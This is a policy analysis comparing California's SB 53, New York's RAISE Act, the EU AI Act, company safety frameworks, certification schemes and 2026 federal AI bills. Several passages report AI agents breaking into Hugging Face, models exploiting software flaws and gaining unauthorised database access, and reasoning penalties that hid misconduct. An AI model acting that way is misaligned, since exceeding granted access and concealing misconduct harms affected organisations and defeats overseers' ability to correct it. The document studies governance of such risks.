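California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The EU's AI Act is older and broader than both state laws.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
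|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Annual revenue of at least $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same criteria | Any with a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or one the regulator designates |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure models |
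| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Disclose whether it took place | Same | Not required by the Act; required by the Code, with exceptions |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
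| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The number of operations, or individual calculations, roughly measures the computing power used in training. In May 2026, public estimates put only three models above the American threshold, all made by xAI or OpenAI, and around fifteen more above the European one. These estimates probably miss some models, since Anthropic has also published a framework to comply with SB 53.

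A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million in Europe, 300 times the maximum for one violation in California.

A company that refuses to sign the voluntary Code of Practice, as Meta did, still has the legal duties the Code explains and has to satisfy the regulator in some other way. The Code also goes further than the Act by requiring outside evaluators, unless a developer's model resembles one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts.

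The laws also differ in what counts as an incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but California decided that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a serious cybersecurity breach, which the Code says developers must report within five days, so the EU's rules might have covered the attack.

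California can't quickly correct such a gap. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General update its definitions, but the final version leaves changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

### A standard, or a company's own promise

A speed limit sets the same maximum for every driver. A different law might let each driver announce a maximum speed and fine those who exceeded their own. It would fine a driver who announced 50 and drove at 55, but not one who announced 90 and drove at 85.

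California's SB 53 mostly requires AI companies to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. It lists topics that a framework must cover, such as how the company judges whether a model is dangerous, but lets the company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into ones that officials can enforce.

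The EU AI Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies regardless of what a company has promised. A regulator could in principle find a developer's safeguards inadequate even if the developer fully followed its own framework. But neither the Act nor the Code sets an acceptable level of risk.

A law like SB 53 can penalize developers for making ambitious safety commitments. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) described this as a possible breach of SB 53. This was only an accusation, but a rival that had never promised such assessments would not have faced it.

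The fine itself is unlikely to worry companies, since $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company SB 53 covers. But an investigation, bad publicity and private lawsuits that cite the breach could cost much more. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to replace "will" with "may" in a framework, or to delete a promise that the company might miss.

SB 53 is also weak at catching breaches. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A company therefore benefits from a vague framework, which is easier to follow and makes violations harder for outsiders to prove.

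Supporters of SB 53 reasonably reply that AI changes faster than detailed rules can, which is why AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency. A fixed standard can also be wrong. If a 2023 law had ordered developers to penalise suspicious statements in a model's reasoning, it would have required a practice that was later found to hide misconduct. SB 53 avoids that danger, and it requires companies to explain important changes to their frameworks publicly, so they cannot weaken a promise unnoticed.

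A law could combine the two approaches by setting a few minimum requirements and letting companies choose how to go beyond them. Regulators might then punish a company for missing the minimum but only require it to disclose missing a more ambitious goal.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic made a similar division on its own. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to serve as the framework the law requires. The document covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by the company's own models and loss of control, and describes how Anthropic protects its model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic kept the RSP as a voluntary policy that can go further than the law or differ from it.

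The goals attached to the RSP show the benefit of the split most clearly. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty combined. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, though it reported success in October. A cautious lawyer would not put a goal like that in a document that the state can enforce. If Anthropic had only one document, it might have kept the goal private or chosen an easier one.

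The drawback is that the RSP, the more ambitious document, has weaker enforcement. Anthropic rewrote it and dropped its pause commitment two months after publishing the compliance framework, and SB 53 gave California no obvious way to object. Because the compliance framework was separate, fear of SB 53 is unlikely to have been the main reason for dropping the pause.

The split reduces the legal risk of making ambitious commitments in the RSP but doesn't remove it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any document, and someone suing Anthropic could cite the RSP in court.

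If the law discourages ambitious promises, companies that use one document for both legal compliance and voluntary commitments should have weakened it more since January 2026 than Anthropic has weakened its RSP. With so few companies, this comparison could only be suggestive. Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment already counts against a simple version of the theory.

### SB 53 after a year, and the states that want auditors

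*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with a Carnegie Endowment group led by Scott Singer, examines SB 53 a year after it passed. It describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. It finds that dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The law has also inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

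Ziosi and the other writers see the verifying half as unfinished. They say California needs stronger evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that could automate AI research. The Hugging Face case supports their point about incidents, since a law meant to gather evidence about AI risks did not require a report on one of the year's most important incidents. The study is a guide to implementing SB 53 and does not estimate the law's effect on safety, including whether it has made any developer more careful.

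Three states have begun work on third-party audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules on what auditors can see and what must be made public. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state could license independent auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

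California passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations, with approval criteria due by May 2027 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029.

California may yet make independent verification compulsory. In September 2026, a year after signing SB 53 without such a requirement, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up the audit laws and to recommend whether to add one. OpenAI had already asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. But developers disagree on how far to go. A Massachusetts proposal would require an independent evaluation every four months, and The Information's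 *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that it divided Anthropic from Google and OpenAI.

### Rivals or deadlines?

Companies wrote and revised their frameworks while these laws were taking shape, so an improvement could be a response to a rival, a legal deadline or both. CSIS describes this process as "coevolution", because the same few companies, academics and advocacy groups helped write most of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then led work on the safety measures in the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani helped with both the Code and the report that shaped SB 53. Ideas could therefore pass from a company to a law and then to another company without anyone copying a competitor directly.

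The timing of new documents suggests that deadlines prompt companies to publish them. Anthropic published its compliance framework days before SB 53 took effect, and other companies had published their first frameworks when the Seoul commitments fell due.

The content of the frameworks gives less support to either explanation, because most of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Deadlines seem to have led developers to produce frameworks, but there is little evidence that the deadlines made them more demanding.

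The Illinois audits could be a better test because they require something few developers do regularly. Researchers could record how each developer tests and monitors its models now, then see whether changes cluster just before the first audit or soon after a rival announces a new practice.

### Certification as a legal bargain

A government can also leave certification voluntary and offer legal protection to companies that accept it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the best-known version. Dean Ball was then a researcher at several policy institutes and now works at OpenAI, which would benefit from such protection. The scheme would work as follows:

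1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private certifiers with technical expertise and independence from the industry.
2. A developer may choose a certifier, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. While certified, the developer is protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits for wrongful injury or loss, when somebody else misuses its model.
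4. The protection ends if the certifier withdraws the certificate, and it never covers reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct.
5. The commission can revoke a certifier's licence for negligence, which removes the protection from all of that certifier's clients.

Ball accepts that tort law works for many harms but thinks it a poor way to govern the misuse of a general-purpose technology. A fraud victim can't sue the telephone company for carrying the call. Juries without technical knowledge would write the first AI safety standards, and most cases would settle without setting a precedent. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. If a start-up's agent built on Anthropic's model caused damage, Anthropic would be the obvious target even if the start-up was more to blame. Only about half the money from tort awards reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the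 American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

The protection deliberately excludes alignment failures. If a model escaped from its developer's test environment and defrauded people, the developer would remain liable. Developers would therefore keep one financial reason to do alignment work, but a certificate would not reduce their liability for a misaligned model. The scheme would strengthen alignment only if certifiers required alignment work in return for protection against misuse claims. That is possible, since Ball lists alignment and control research among the safeguards that a governance system should encourage.

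Companies that a certificate protects from damages may take less care. Suppose monitoring its customers would cost a developer 10 and prevent 15 in damages for misuse. An uncertified developer would save 5 by monitoring. If a certificate protected it from those damages, it would instead save 10 by not monitoring, unless the certifier required it. The certifier's standard therefore has to include every worthwhile precaution that developers would otherwise have taken because of the threat of lawsuits.

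The same reasoning can favour certification. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents 40 of harm, but victims would recover only 8 of that in court. The threat of lawsuits is not enough to make the developer take the precaution, but a certifier could require it. Whether the bargain improves safety depends on whether the certifier requires more precaution than developers would take under the threat of lawsuits.

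Developers might also choose the most lenient certifier, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. The threat to revoke a certifier's licence is meant to prevent this, because a careful company would not want to lose its protection from lawsuits over another client's carelessness. But with only a few frontier developers, revoking one licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits at once, and a commission might hesitate to do that. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument intended for serious misconduct. Random reinspection would let the commission detect leniency before a disaster and correct it with a milder measure.

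Legislators could also offer weaker protection from liability. Ball suggests limiting the protection to harms below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage, or replacing it with a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. He expects weaker protection to attract fewer companies. California's SB 813 offers even less. Moses notes that under the bill an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. If few developers apply for certification, it may be because the reward is small rather than because they dislike certification.

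Even without such laws, voluntary standards can affect lawsuits. In a negligence case, an American court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may consider what other companies in the industry do. A developer that skipped a test all its rivals ran would have trouble defending that choice, even if it had never promised to run the test. A demanding certificate could therefore raise standards among developers that never apply for it.

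But a weak standard might help a careless company by making poor practice look normal. Courts don't have to accept common practice as a defence. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, although few owners supplied radios at the time. If a company breaks its own safety policy, the policy can also count as evidence against it. Negligence law may therefore reward a developer for meeting an industry standard but discourage it from promising more.

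### When voluntary action weakens support for law

Companies may adopt voluntary measures partly to avoid compulsory ones. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm, activists who can boycott it and a regulator who can impose rules. In the model, when the regulator is active, the firm regulates itself to prevent public regulation. The option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Whether the saving is worth the delay depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime, which is a serious concern when AI models are improving so quickly.

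Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether this strategy works on the people who might demand regulation. They asked American voters, environmental activists and government officials about strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described voluntary action by companies and asked again. In these descriptions, companies would use either 30% or 70% recycled material, and either half or all of the industry would take part.

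Even modest voluntary programmes reduced support for the strict rules in all three groups, especially when every company joined. In simulations based on these results (Malhotra, 2019), the side that favoured regulation dominated in 68% of cases when there was no self-regulation. A modest industry-wide programme cut this to 16%, and a demanding one cut it to 4%. Companies therefore gained most of the political benefit by acting together, even when the programme was modest.

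This is worrying for industry-wide AI pledges, which tend to be broad and modest. But the White House Accord does not include Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign developer, so it may be less persuasive than a pledge by the whole industry. The experiments also concerned packaging and similar environmental issues, and people may be harder to reassure about a technology they think could kill them, particularly after its developers have publicly missed their own commitments.

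Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that voluntary action by companies can also increase support for regulation, depending on people's political orientation. In two studies, they told people that companies were adopting contested practices, such as buying cage-free eggs or sustainable wood, and measured support for laws requiring those practices.

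The two sets of results may be compatible. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies were already doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further. Voluntary action could make the first kind of law look practical and the second kind unnecessary. The history of AI legislation fits this explanation, since published frameworks became compulsory and the shutdown requirement disappeared. Researchers could easily test the explanation by telling some people about companies' voluntary audits and then asking them about both compulsory audits and compulsory government approval.

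### Commitments in the debate over federal law

The American government has chosen a voluntary arrangement over a compulsory one. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, White House officials considered requiring the most capable models to go through a safety process before release. CSIS notes that June's executive order only set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. Five developers had already agreed to such tests, which made it easier to argue that requiring them was unnecessary. But the administration had opposed AI regulation from the start, so it might have rejected a compulsory process anyway.

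Campaigners have tried to stop voluntary commitments from replacing legislation. On 16 September 2026, two weeks before companies signed the Accord, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition called the companies' recent commitments a step forward but said they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It asked for compulsory audits and for standards set by the government.

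Developers have also tried to shape the law directly. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have required outside evaluations. But the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

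*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) also criticises the bill because it would have let evaluators certify themselves, required the government to get a court order to stop a model, and overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The government could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim does praise the bill's provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

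Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated ideas the company had promoted for months and did not include everything Anthropic wanted to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his remarks at length. Cimino accepted that the language on state laws was not precise enough, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would rewrite it. A company can evidently want both compulsory audits and limits on what the government may do with the results.

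If federal law overrides state law, a federal law modelled on voluntary practice could replace stronger state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) described an early federal proposal that would have suspended state rules for three years. That proposal led to the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) presents as a way to replace a patchwork of state laws with national standards for audits and incident reports.

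By December, the debate had shifted to a revised FRONTIER Act and two newer proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What models would have to meet |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
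| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Standards set by the government, and possibly limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The Accord did not stop Congress from considering stricter laws, since two of these proposals appeared about two months after companies signed it. It may still have reduced support for them. The summer's incidents and the Democrats' coming control of Congress increased support, and nobody can say how strong the bills would have been without the Accord.

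Two of the three federal proposals now include verification organisations, which began as a voluntary idea. If Congress passed either proposal, the certifiers that California is preparing for developers who volunteer could end up examining every frontier developer. The SAFE AI Act would rely less on certifiers, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if it passed in January 2027, developers would work mainly under state law and their own commitments until the middle of 2028.
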